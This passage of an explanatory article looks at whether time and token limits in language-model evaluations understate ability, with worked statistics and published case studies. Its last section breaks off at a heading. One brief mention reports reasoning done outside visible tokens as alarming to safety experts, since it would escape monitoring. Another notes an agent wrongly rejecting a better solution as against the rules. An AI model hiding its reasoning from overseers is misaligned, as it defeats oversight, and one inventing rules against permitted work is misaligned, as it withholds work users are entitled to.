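# Time limits in language-model evaluation: testing whether a cut-off model was about to succeed

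## What a time limit does to a model's run, and the objection to it

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Reasoning models, the kind most evaluators now test, generate a long stretch of working before they answer. In it they try an approach, check it, drop it and start again, all in ordinary tokens. A hard problem can take tens of thousands of tokens, and a grader has nothing to mark until the answer appears.

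Evaluators run such models through a harness, the software that sends each task to the model, runs any tools the model calls (such as a code interpreter), enforces limits and records results. Limits control spending, because providers charge by the token. They also end runs that might otherwise continue indefinitely, since a connection can hang and a model can get stuck repeating the same paragraph. A run that a limit stops before the model has finished is called a cut-off run, and many evaluators score it as a failure.

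Sometimes that is the right score. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, give the example of self-driving cars, where a prediction that arrives after the deadline is useless. But the score can mislead when it is read as a measure of what the model can do at all. Sun and colleagues tested 30 models on mathematics problems under output limits and warn that an abrupt stop tends to understate ability, because the model may not yet have written down any answer.

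### Four kinds of limit

With a wall-clock cap, the harness stops the run after a set time, such as 30 minutes, whatever the model is doing. A token cap limits the number of tokens the model may generate or process.

A turn limit caps the number of rounds for an agent, a model that alternates between generating text and using tools. For example, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) let small models run code up to ten times per problem in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*.

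The context window is the maximum amount of text, including both prompt and output, that a model can take into account at once. It is a property of the model, so the evaluator doesn't choose it. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models whose context windows ranged from 128,000 tokens to just over a million.

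A run ends at whichever limit it reaches first, and a log entry reading "incomplete" doesn't show which one that was. If an evaluator lifts a wall-clock cap, the runs may stop at the provider's token cap instead.

### Seconds and tokens

Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much computation a run received. A model that generates r tokens a second under a wall-clock cap of T seconds can produce at most r × T tokens. With a 30-minute (1,800-second) cap, the same model working on the same task can produce up to 72,000 tokens at 40 tokens a second, but up to 216,000 at 120.

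Generation speed depends on the provider, the load on its servers at the time and the hardware. The evaluator controls little of this, though sending a few hundred tasks at once may well slow generation. The timer usually covers more than generation. If retries and a slow test suite take 10 of the 30 minutes, the slower model has room for 48,000 tokens. With a fast provider, the model may fill its context window first. Continuous output at 120 tokens a second fills DeepSeek V3.2's 163,840-token window in under 23 minutes, so unless the harness trims the history, the model runs out of context before it reaches the 30-minute cap.

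Speed can even affect which of two models looks better. Sun and colleagues converted token budgets into waiting times on real devices and found that medium-sized models often did best under tight limits, but larger ones overtook them as the limits loosened.

Token counts are also imperfect. A token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and some computation may produce no tokens to count. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) carried a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the sequential reasoning of most such models. Still, for a given model, a limit of 72,000 tokens allows the same amount of output on a busy day as on a quiet one, while a half-hour limit may not.

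### Three claims in one objection

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model gets one run at each of 200 tasks, with a wall-clock limit of 30 minutes per run. It solves 40 tasks, gives a wrong answer on 130, and is still generating when the harness stops it on the other 30. The evaluator counts those 30 as failures and reports a score of 20%. A critic objects that the limit gave the model too little compute, and that it might have succeeded with more time.

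This objection is reasonable, since larger budgets often raise scores. But it depends on three claims that need different evidence: that the time limit stopped runs, that those runs would otherwise have succeeded, and that there were enough of them to change the conclusion.

If a harness logs why each run ended, evaluators can calculate the cap-hit rate, which is the share of runs that the time limit stopped. Here it is 30 out of 200, or 15%. If it were zero, the objection would not apply.

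The final scores don't show whether those runs would have succeeded with more time. A critic who thinks they were about to succeed is predicting that a modest extension, perhaps to 40 minutes, would turn a good part of them into solutions, and an experiment can refute that. If the critic means only that the runs would have succeeded eventually, even a run still going after ten hours would not refute the claim, because the critic has set no deadline. It is worth finding out which claim the critic means before spending money on an experiment.

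Whether enough of the stopped runs would have succeeded to matter depends on the conclusion being drawn. The conclusion that the model fails most of these tasks holds even if all 30 stopped runs would have succeeded, but the conclusion that it is worse than its rival, which solved 45, is wrong if six of them would have. A cap is binding when it changes results because some of the runs it stops would otherwise have succeeded, so a cap can stop many runs without being binding.

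### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models four puzzles whose difficulty increases in steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one; the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

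The models had to write out every move without tools, and a simulator checked the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had a limit of 64,000 tokens, or nearly 27 minutes of output at 40 tokens a second. Each model had 25 tries at each level of difficulty.

Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to about zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. The models' reasoning grew longer with difficulty until close to the point of collapse and then became shorter, although most runs were well below the limit. This shortening was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on what these models gain from more computation.

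Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply for which the language model Claude Opus did most of the writing, blamed the design of the experiment. A Hanoi move in the required format takes about 10 tokens, so the length of a bare answer follows directly from the number of disks:

| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Tokens for the list of moves | Fits in 64,000 tokens? |
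|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 | yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,200 | yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 | yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 | no |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 | no |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million | no |

Goedecke's blog post on the Apple paper described puzzles of up to twenty disks. A model could not have solved those, however well it reasoned.

So the limit did make the largest puzzles impossible, but it does not explain the collapse. The best evidence is the reply's own history. An early version assumed that models write out the full list of moves again at every step of their reasoning. On that assumption, the number of tokens needed grows with the square of the number of moves, which puts the ceiling at six or seven disks, almost exactly where accuracy fell. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. The corrected version puts the ceiling at 12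 or 13 disks, and Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapses well before that. The remaining argument is that models cut long answers short on their own. Lawsen cites output in which a model breaks off "to avoid making this too long".

Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper. They dropped the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and pointed out that the first wrong move comes early. With 10 disks, it typically comes within the first hundred or so of 1,023 moves, and with 8 disks, it comes at around move 40 of 255. The model was not short of tokens when it made these errors.

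Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and that the Apple study had marked models down for failing to find one. The revised paper uses only five pairs or fewer, though it describes the change as a matter of puzzle dynamics without fully acknowledging the mistake. On the remaining puzzles, accuracy still mostly collapses at three pairs, a problem that takes 11 moves and is too short for any output limit to affect.

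Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials to give a firm figure. The models evidently knew the algorithm, but carrying it out step by step is a different skill. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models' performance still collapsed at about the same point.

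The token cap made success impossible above 12 disks. But the collapse happened at 8 to 10 disks, where the models still had tokens left, and there is little reason to think that more would have helped.

Later work mostly agrees. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports new Tower of Hanoi runs with a cap of 30,000 tokens, which no run reached. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) removed answer length as a factor by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Over ten trials at each size, success still dropped at around eight disks. The same model solved River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four, but did worst with four or five pairs when the boat held three, so puzzle size alone did not explain its failures.

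The actual cause of the Hanoi collapse is less settled. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds the same fall in accuracy on a 10-disk variant and attributes it to an accumulation of small errors rather than a failure of reasoning. In the simplest form of that idea, a model that gets each token right with probability p gets T tokens right with probability pᵀ. At p = 0.999, a list of 10,000 tokens comes out perfect less than once in 20,000 attempts. Shojaee and colleagues had removed the randomness by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token, and it still collapsed. Random sampling therefore does not explain the collapse, but small errors still could, because a model can also make them deterministically.

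Errors can also be caught at each step, before they accumulate. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into single steps and has models vote on each one. It solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million steps, without a mistake.

The 2025 models are long out of date, but newer models show the same pattern. Utsho and colleagues ran nine puzzles on models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro and found sharp drops in accuracy beyond a certain difficulty, which longer reasoning did not reliably prevent. Koplow and colleagues asked models to recover the next term of a hidden logical formula, given the earlier ones. With 127 earlier terms, Sol 5.6 (OpenAI) and Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) each got 3 out of 100 right without tools, though every one of those requests ran to completion. With a tool for running code, they got 50 and 49 out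 of 50. Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, reports a similar gap on a permutation task, with 76–94% accuracy using tools and 17–42% from written reasoning alone. On tasks like these, lack of a code interpreter limits a model's accuracy far more than lack of time.

Koplow and colleagues also handled their unfinished runs well. At 255 earlier terms, four of Sol's 50 requests with tools ended in server errors. The paper reports the score both ways, as 44 of 46 finished runs and as 44 of 50 with the errors counted as failures, so readers can see that the choice doesn't change the conclusion.

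### What a cut-off run might have become

The limit mostly did not stop the runs in question in the Apple puzzles, but it did stop 30 runs in the invented evaluation. Without the limit, each of those 30 could have produced a correct answer, which is the only outcome that helps the critic, or it could have produced a wrong answer, given up, entered a loop, or never ended.

Some runs need only a higher limit to succeed. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 reaches near-perfect accuracy on a set of problems while its reasoning grows in proportion to their size. A tight limit would make it fail the large instances only because they need more reasoning. But long reasoning can also end in wrong answers. On one of the same problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro used thousands of tokens, and its accuracy still fell to about 75% as the instances grew.

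*A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) shows both outcomes in one model. GPT-5 had to work out the results of small programs under various token caps. It needed some minimum number of tokens to solve programs in the usual notation. When the programs were in an unfamiliar notation, it used more tokens and still failed to solve them when the cap was raised. The failed puzzle runs in the Apple study suggest one way this happens, because the model often fixed on an early wrong attempt and used the rest of the budget on it.

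A run that gives up produces text that stops short of a full attempt, like the Hanoi answer that Lawsen cites. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give a clear example of a loop. They asked two copies of Gemini to solve the Tower of Hanoi in dialogue, and in most trials the pair made legal moves back and forth indefinitely without getting nearer to the goal. A run can also continue without repeating itself or converging, in which case only the context window or some other limit will end it.

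When a run is cut off at minute 30, it can be hard to tell whether the model was about to succeed or was stuck. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Gilpin, 2026) treats reasoning as a dynamical system, like a ball rolling over a landscape, and finds that it can stay trapped for long periods near attempts that are almost correct. An almost finished solution at the cutoff is therefore weaker evidence that the model was about to succeed than it seems, because the last step might have taken another minute or several more hours.

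A cut-off run also has no single fixed future. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so two continuations from the same point can end differently. With its normal randomness, DeepSeek-R1 solved the 8-disk Hanoi in 18.2% of its attempts, and only chance separated those attempts from the rest. In Gilpin's "fractal basins", the boundaries between starting points that lead to different outcomes are so intricate that a tiny difference can also change where the reasoning ends up. "It would have succeeded" is therefore a claim about how likely the run was to reach a correct answer, and it needs to specify by when.

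## Finding out from existing runs whether the limit mattered

The logs of a finished evaluation can show whether a limit stopped runs, and they give some evidence of whether those runs would have succeeded. Without any new runs, the evaluator can count how many runs each limit stopped, then calculate what the scores would have been under a tighter limit.

### Counting the runs that each limit stopped

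If a harness records every unsuccessful run as "incorrect", nobody can later tell a timeout from a wrong answer. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, describe a system for evaluating agents that stores the grader's verdict separately from the way the run ended, which keeps timeouts, exhausted budgets, crashes and failed calls to the provider distinct from wrong answers. In their failure analysis, they counted a run as out of budget only if the log contained an explicit signal, such as a timeout or a finish reason. A long output did not qualify, and neither did a timeout inside a single tool call, since the run can continue after that.

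Repetitive text is a poor substitute for such a signal. On HLE-Verifiable, a set of hard exam questions, 37% of failed runs in the OpenCode harness and 39% in the ZeroClaw harness contained repetitive cycles. But 13% of OpenCode's failed runs had exhausted a budget, while none of ZeroClaw's had.

Connection errors need their own count because a rerun often fixes them. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent prove properties of software specifications, with a program checking each proof. In one experiment, the agent failed on eight of 500 tasks. The researchers describe all eight as running out of budget in the main text, but attribute four of them to provider errors in the appendix. They reran those four with identical settings, and all succeeded. Someone who had counted them as cap hits could easily have taken those successes as proof that the budget was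 too small.

Evaluators should also break the count down by model, because an average can hide a model that the limit often cuts off. Strelbytska and colleagues also tested eleven models that could submit a proof to the checker up to ten times, with a limit of 128,000 tokens per reply for most of them. They examined 1,989 failed runs, all on tasks that the model never solved. The token limit had cut off the final reply in only 1–2% of these runs. On the two new sets of tasks, though, all the truncated replies came from one model, Sonnet-5. On one of those sets, the limit cut off the final reply in 40% of Sonnet-5's 15 failed runs.

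The same runs show why each limit needs a separate count. Few failed runs ended on a truncated reply, but 95–99% of failed runs had used all ten checks. Strelbytska and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute did not cause the failures. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because ten checks is also a limit, and the share of runs that reached it doesn't show whether an eleventh check would have helped. It probably would not have helped gpt-oss-120b, because 82% of its final attempts on the new tasks still failed on syntax. The answer is less clear for GPT-5.6-terra, which succeeded in 61% of its runs on one set and averaged 6.8 calls per run, which implies that its successful runs took about five calls.

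The share of responses cut off by a limit can differ widely between models even when it is low overall. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) collected ten responses from each of ten models to 2,787 competition mathematics problems, with each response capped at 4,096 tokens. The cap stopped 3.4% of all responses. On the problems they held back for testing, it stopped 0.2% of responses from Qwen2.5 14B and 9.7% from Qwen3.5 9B.

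A breakdown by task can reveal a different problem when tasks share a time limit. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, built an evaluation kit for a coding competition in which agents attempt tasks one after another, with 12 hours for the whole list. A slow agent loses the tasks at the end, however easy they are.

Nguyen also measured how many tokens a model can write in eight minutes, the time limit for each task. On the competition's hardware, a model with 31 billion parameters generates about 35 tokens a second, or at most about 17,000 within the limit. The smaller E4B model is nearly three times as fast, and the same limit is "rarely what stops" it. But when eight requests with long prompts ran at once, the larger model slowed to 9.2 tokens a second, or about 4,400 tokens in eight minutes. A high cap-hit rate may therefore be due more to server load than to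 the solver's own speed.

In some evaluations, every run is supposed to reach the limit, so the cap-hit rate is uninformative. It is more useful to count the runs that were still improving near the end. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models AI research tasks with budgets of 40 hours of GPU time and 120 hours of elapsed time. A run ends when either budget runs out, and the instructions forbid the model to stop early. Graders then score the submission the model selected. After 30 GPU hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved their score, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's, so a larger budget would probably help Fable 5.1 more often.

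### Re-scoring at lower caps

If the limit stopped some runs, the next step is to re-score the evaluation at shorter limits. The evaluator picks a shorter limit, such as 20 minutes, and counts every run that took longer as a failure, even if its answer was correct. Repeating this with several limits gives a curve of accuracy against the time limit.

Here are two ways the invented evaluation from the previous section could have reached its result at 30 minutes, with each cell giving correct, wrong and unfinished runs:

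| Limit | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 31 / 70 / 99 | 12 / 70 / 118 |
| 20 minutes | 39 / 115 / 46 | 27 / 115 / 58 |
| 25 minutes | 40 / 124 / 36 | 34 / 124 / 42 |
| 30 minutes | 40 / 130 / 30 | 40 / 130 / 30 |

Both versions have the same final score and cap-hit rate. In version A, none of the 36 runs still going at minute 25 produced a correct answer by minute 30, so a modest extension looks unlikely to add much. In version B, six of the 42 runs still going at minute 25 produced a correct answer by minute 30, which makes the critic's case much stronger.

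Zhou and colleagues applied this check to real runs of three models, each tested on its own and in three agent harnesses, making four systems. Each system had 6,848 runs, each limited to 9,300 seconds (just over two and a half hours). They re-scored the runs at 17 lower caps. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, some lower cap kept at least 99% of the original accuracy. Wherever at least two caps met that standard for all four systems, the ranking was the same at each of those caps.

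This result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because "some smaller cap" could be just below the real limit. The run times suggest that most curves flattened much earlier. The average median was between 217 and 429 seconds depending on the system, and the average 90th percentile was below 1,650 seconds.

The exception was Qwen3.5-27B in the OpenCode harness on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. It answered about 145 correctly, so under a lower cap it could lose only one correct answer and still keep 99% of its accuracy. Every lower cap fell below 99%, so at least two correct answers must have come very late. Others may have been close to completion when the limit cut them off, so the limit may explain part of the gap between its score of 73% and the 80% that the same model reached without a harness.

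Evaluators who log both time and tokens should re-score on both, because Zhou and colleagues found that the two can rank systems differently. On AIME 26, a mathematics competition, Qwen used 24.6% fewer output tokens in the OpenCode harness than on its own but took 49.6% longer. A tight time limit would therefore tend to hurt the OpenCode runs first, and a tight token limit the runs without it. Gemma-4-31B showed the reverse on GPQA-Diamond, where the ZeroClaw harness made it write more but finish sooner. Server load varied across these runs, so the times don't cleanly measure each system's speed.

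### When truncating a finished run is exact

Re-scoring assumes that a run with a 10-minute limit would have been identical to the first 10 minutes of a run with a 30-minute limit. This is true if the limit does nothing except stop the run, so the model is given no information about it and the harness does nothing different as it approaches. Jiang and colleagues rely on this assumption to evaluate eight token caps, from 256 to 4,096, with a single set of responses.

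If a model knows its deadline, truncating a long run only approximates a run with a shorter limit. In the research tasks of Jaffe and Sherburn, the model can check at any time how much of its GPU budget it has used, and it has to use the whole budget. A model with 40 hours might spend the first ten on exploratory experiments it would skip with only 20. Its score at hour 20 would then understate what it could do with a 20-hour budget.

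This affects how to interpret their main measure, which compares the GPU hours that a model and a human expert needed to reach the same score. That usually means taking one of the two scores partway through a 40-hour run. The comparison is fair because both had the same budget. But a model that reached the expert's score at hour 20 might have ended with a different score if its run had been limited to 20 hours.

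A limit can also influence a run through the harness, for instance if the harness prompts the model for a final answer when time is nearly up. Runs often share a server, so a lower time cap would have ended the slow ones sooner and left more capacity for the rest. In Nguyen's measurements with long prompts, the 31-billion-parameter model generated 36 tokens a second when it handled one request and 29 per request when it handled four at once. Re-scoring at a lower time cap, unlike re-scoring at a lower token cap, can therefore make the cap look slightly more harmful than it would have been.

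### Why the curve ends at the real cap

Re-scoring can't show what would have happened above the actual limit, since nobody knows how the cut-off runs would have ended. A flat curve makes late successes less likely but doesn't rule them out. The cut-off runs may be on the hardest tasks, and correct answers to those might all take longer than the limit.

Extending the curve past the time limit assumes that runs would keep finishing at the same rates, which they might not. In version B, one in seven of the runs still going at minute 25 finished correctly in the next five minutes, and another one in seven finished with a wrong answer. If those rates continued for ten more minutes, about seven of the 30 cut-off runs would succeed, enough to overtake the rival model that solved 45 tasks.

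The evaluator can test such an extrapolation on the existing data by pretending that the limit was 20 minutes and predicting the next ten. In version B, 15 of the 118 runs still going at minute 10 had succeeded by minute 20. At that rate, about seven of the 58 runs still going at minute 20 would have succeeded by minute 30, but 13 did. In version A, the same method predicts about four more successes, but there was only one. A method that misses this badly within the observed period can't be trusted to predict what would happen after it. To find that out, evaluators need runs with a higher limit, such as the budget sweeps described in a later section.

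### Correct, wrong or unfinished

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a trial ends while a patient is still alive, because they know only that the patient survived at least until then. They call the survival time right-censored. When patients can die of several causes, death from one rules out death from the others, so the causes are called competing risks.

Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to language models in a statistical model called CRATER. A run can finish with a correct answer or a wrong one, and either outcome rules out the other. A run that reaches the cap is right-censored. They measure the length of a run in tokens, but the method works equally well with minutes. At any point t, three probabilities describe a run:

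- F₁(t) is the probability that it has finished correctly by t.
- F₂(t) is the probability that it has finished with a wrong answer by t.
- S(t) is the probability that it is still unfinished at t.

The three always add up to 1.

One of their examples asks for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. The shortcut is that any odd prime factor of this number must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 16, so the first candidates are 17, 97 and 113. The number is not divisible by 17. For 97, repeated squaring gives remainders of 33 for 2019², 22 for 2019⁴ and 96 for 2019⁸. Adding 1 to the last remainder gives 97, so 97 divides the number and is the answer.

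Jiang and colleagues show three responses to this question from Qwen3-8B. One used the shortcut and answered 97 after 1,478 tokens. Another also used it but calculated the first remainder as 13 instead of 33, so it rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third tested small primes one at a time and was still working on 43 when it reached the 4,096-token cap.

If these three responses were the whole data set, the estimates would be:

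| Tokens | F₁ (correct) | F₂ (wrong) | S (unfinished) | Accuracy among finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none finished |
| 2,000 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 100% |
| 3,500 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% |
| 4,096 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% |

The critic wants to know how likely a cut-off run was to succeed if it had continued for a further d tokens or minutes. The formula follows from the definitions. To succeed in that period, a run must finish correctly between the cap C and C + d, and the share of all runs that do so is F₁(C + d) − F₁(C). Only a share S(C) of the runs is still unfinished at the cap. For a run that was cut off, the chance of success is therefore

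[F₁(C + d) − F₁(C)] / S(C).

We can calculate every term from existing runs for any cap below the real one. A cap of 1,000 tokens would have cut off all three responses, and one of them finished correctly within the next 1,000 tokens, so the chance is (1/3 − 0) / 1 = 1/3. A cap of 2,000 would have cut off two responses, and neither had succeeded by 4,096 tokens, so the chance is (1/3 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 0.

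At the real cap, F₁(4,096) and S(4,096) are both 1/3, but the data up to the cap don't determine F₁(4,096 + d), which depends on how the third response would have ended. If it would have reached 97 within the extra tokens, F₁ rises to 2/3 and the formula gives 1. If it would have given a wrong answer or continued indefinitely, F₁ stays at 1/3 and the formula gives 0.

More runs with the same limit would not help. A cut-off run shows only that it lasted until C, so two curves that agree up to C and then diverge fit the data equally well. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues model nothing beyond 4,096 tokens. In the invented evaluation, F₁ is 0.20 and S is 0.15 at minute 30. F₁ at minute 40 could be anything from 0.20 to 0.35, so a run cut off at minute 30 could have had any chance from 0 to 1 of succeeding by minute 40.

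The text of the third response gives a rough idea of how much work was left. The 13th odd prime is 43, and the 24th is 97. If the model was taking the primes in order, it was about halfway through when the cap stopped it, and at the same pace it needed nearly 4,000 more tokens. It could also have made an arithmetic mistake at any of the remaining primes. It was not about to succeed, although it might have eventually.

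### Why accuracy among finished runs misleads

Leaving out the cut-off runs because their outcomes are missing can make a model look better under a tighter limit. Accuracy among the remaining runs is F₁(t) / [F₁(t) + F₂(t)]. In the three-response example, this figure is 50% at 3,500 tokens but 100% at 2,000, because the tighter limit removes the slow wrong answer from the calculation.

The effect on a comparison between models can be large. These are three of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested, with 13,870 responses each:

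| | Gemma4 31B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 13,496 | 12,235 | 12,115 |
| Wrong | 330 | 285 | 1,625 |
| Stopped by the cap | 44 | 1,350 | 130 |
| Accuracy, all runs | 97.3% | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy, finished runs only | 97.6% | 97.7% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy if every stopped run had succeeded | 97.6% | 97.9% | 88.3% |

Qwen3.5 9B looks as good as Gemma4 31B among finished runs, but across all runs it is nine points behind and roughly level with Qwen3 14B. Its success rate among finished runs reflects its ability only if its 1,350 stopped runs would have succeeded equally often.

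For some models, there is reason to doubt that the stopped runs were about to succeed. For all ten models, the rate at which unfinished runs reached a correct answer rose early and then declined. For the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and for Gemma4 31B, it eventually fell below the rate for wrong answers, so late answers were more often wrong than right. Qwen3.5 9B showed no such reversal within 4,096 tokens. Its stopped runs may well have had a good chance of succeeding, but these data can't confirm it.

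The last row of the table shows the most points each model could have lost because of the cap. For Qwen3 14B, that is less than one point, so the cap can't explain its low score. For Qwen3.5 9B, it is almost ten points, enough to close the whole gap to Gemma4 31B. An evaluator with money for only a few new runs should spend it on Qwen3.5 9B.

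## Reading what the model was doing when it was cut off

If the harness saved a cut-off run's output as it arrived, an evaluator can read the last few thousand tokens. They may show the model writing up its answer, trying new ideas, or repeating the same sentence over and over.

The first step is to confirm that the limit ended the run. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) distinguishes models that run out of tokens while reasoning from models that stop without giving an answer. In one test, 41.8% of responses were unfinished, and 39.8% had run out of tokens. In another, 55.1% were unfinished, but only 0.4% had run out. A higher limit might let some of the models that ran out of tokens finish, but it would not help those that stopped on their own.

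### Four end states

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Put the World Back*, offer a scheme for classifying the final stretch. They gave the model GLM-5.3-Flash six to eight news summaries, and it had to pick the order of events from four options. To help, it got a list of dates in random order and a series of numbers that scored events from conflict to cooperation. Each run had a limit of 22,000 tokens. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then read 632 runs and gave each cut-off run one of four labels:

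| End state | What the final stretch contains |
|---|---|
| Still working | New analysis up to the cut, with no earlier conclusion that the model had abandoned |
| Answer reached, then reopened | A return to the question after the model had stated an answer as its conclusion |
| Answer reached, output cut off | A firm answer that the model was still writing up |
| Repetition | The same text or the same check again and again, with no real new step |

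If the final stretch is mostly repetition, the repetition label applies even when the model stated an answer earlier. The labeller therefore also recorded the last answer the model had stated, and was told not to guess one. It also had to copy out the last substantive sentence before the cut, so that a person can check the label against the text.

The third state supports the critic most, because with a slightly higher limit the model would almost certainly have produced an answer, right or wrong. A model that had reopened its answer might have confirmed or changed it.

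Huang and colleagues don't report how many runs ended in each state. The nearest figure is the share that hit the limit without naming an option, which was 10% when the model had all the dates and 42% when the dates were removed. Removing the dates also lowered accuracy from 52% to 12%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. If the model had guessed in the undecided 42% of runs, its score would have risen by about ten points, so on a multiple-choice test some cut-off runs would have "succeeded" without solving anything. One cut-off run wrote "Hmm, I'm fairly confident Accuse = -5.0? Hmm, hmm." as it spent its last tokens trying to recall a table of conflict scores.

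To check the labels, Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 36 of the runs again without seeing the first labels, and agreed on the end state in 34. Cohen's kappa was 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This overstates the agreement, because half of the 36 runs had finished, the labellers knew which, and those runs were automatically labelled "not applicable". The two labellers probably agreed on 16 of the 18 cut-off runs. Both are also Claude models, so they may make the same mistakes.

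Keyword rules are a poor substitute for a reader. Huang and colleagues tried them for a different label, and the resulting labels matched a second labeller's barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.08).

### Detecting loops with a program

A simple program can find only one end state, repetition. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) ran three models 30 times each on 500 mathematics problems, with a cap of 65,536 tokens. Of the 45,000 responses, 31 reached the cap.

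Chen's test checks whether the last 4,096 tokens of a response repeat with some period p of up to 2,048 tokens. For each p, it compares each token with the one p places earlier, and it reports a loop if at least 95% of positions match. The longest period is half of the 4,096 tokens, so they always hold at least two full copies of any repeated text. The test found a loop in 25 of the 31 responses, and in four of those the loop was a single repeated token.

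The 95% threshold could flag a run that was making progress. A model that tests primes one at a time might repeat a 40-token passage for each prime, changing only the number. If the number is one token, 97.5% of positions match. That did not happen here, since all 25 responses matched at every position.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, detected loops with a test that works on plain text. The test takes the last 64 characters, finds the nearest earlier place where they occur, and treats the distance as the length of one cycle. It then follows the pattern backwards until it breaks, and reports a loop if the repeated stretch covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. They tried seven small open models on programming tasks with a budget of 32,000 tokens. Of the runs that spent the whole budget on reasoning, 94% ended in a loop,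 while only 1% of the runs that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still answered contained one.

A loop is therefore good evidence that a modest extension would have produced more repetition, though some models escape. In Chen's data, five long responses from Llama-3.3-70B repeated themselves and then stopped on their own. A loop is also weak evidence about whether the model can solve the task. The other two models in that experiment produced 22 of the 25 loops but solved 96% of their attempts.

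Both tests miss repetition that isn't exact. Twist and colleagues warn that theirs may miss a model that repeats the same argument in new words. *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026) describes models whose text broke down into word fragments. These models often hit the token limit, but an exact-repetition test rarely flagged them.

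In an example from the same paper, a model correctly calculated an electron's average spin as −12ħ/25, then kept announcing the answer instead of stopping. An evaluator should therefore search the whole output for an answer, including the part before a loop. In *GVS5H* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B hit a 128,000-token cap in 150 of 500 programming runs, but only 35 of the 500 contained no code, so at least 115 of the cut-off runs contained some. Many contained a complete solution. A harness that ignores this code may count a solved task as a failure.

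### Agents that took only a few actions

The final stretch of an agent's run includes its actions as well as its reasoning. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOLAB*, gave agents 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Eleven models made three attempts at each task, and about a quarter of the attempts, 302 in all, scored zero. Xu and colleagues read all 302 and sorted them into four groups:

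- The agent ran out of time or context without submitting anything.
- It submitted something that earned no points.
- It broke a rule of the task.
- Something outside its control failed, such as a server.

These groups describe how a run failed, but the critic also needs to know how close it was to succeeding. The first group would include both an agent that was one edit away from a working program and one that had barely begun.

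Some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, spent two hours on very long reasoning and took only a few actions. None of the proprietary models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did this. Kimi K2.6 timed out in all three attempts at one puzzle after 2 to 11 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro took fewer than ten actions in nine of its 12 attempts at programming graphics chips.

The time limit clearly restricted what the agent could do in runs like these, but there is little sign that the agent was about to succeed. Kimi took 2 to 11 steps in two hours, an average of 11 minutes to an hour per step, so ten more minutes might not have been enough for even one more. The best results in AUTOLAB came from agents that tested and revised their work many times.

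Extra time can also make a result worse. On another task, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a better solution than the one it submitted, but wrongly rejected it as against the rules.

### Nine runs at a 90-minute limit

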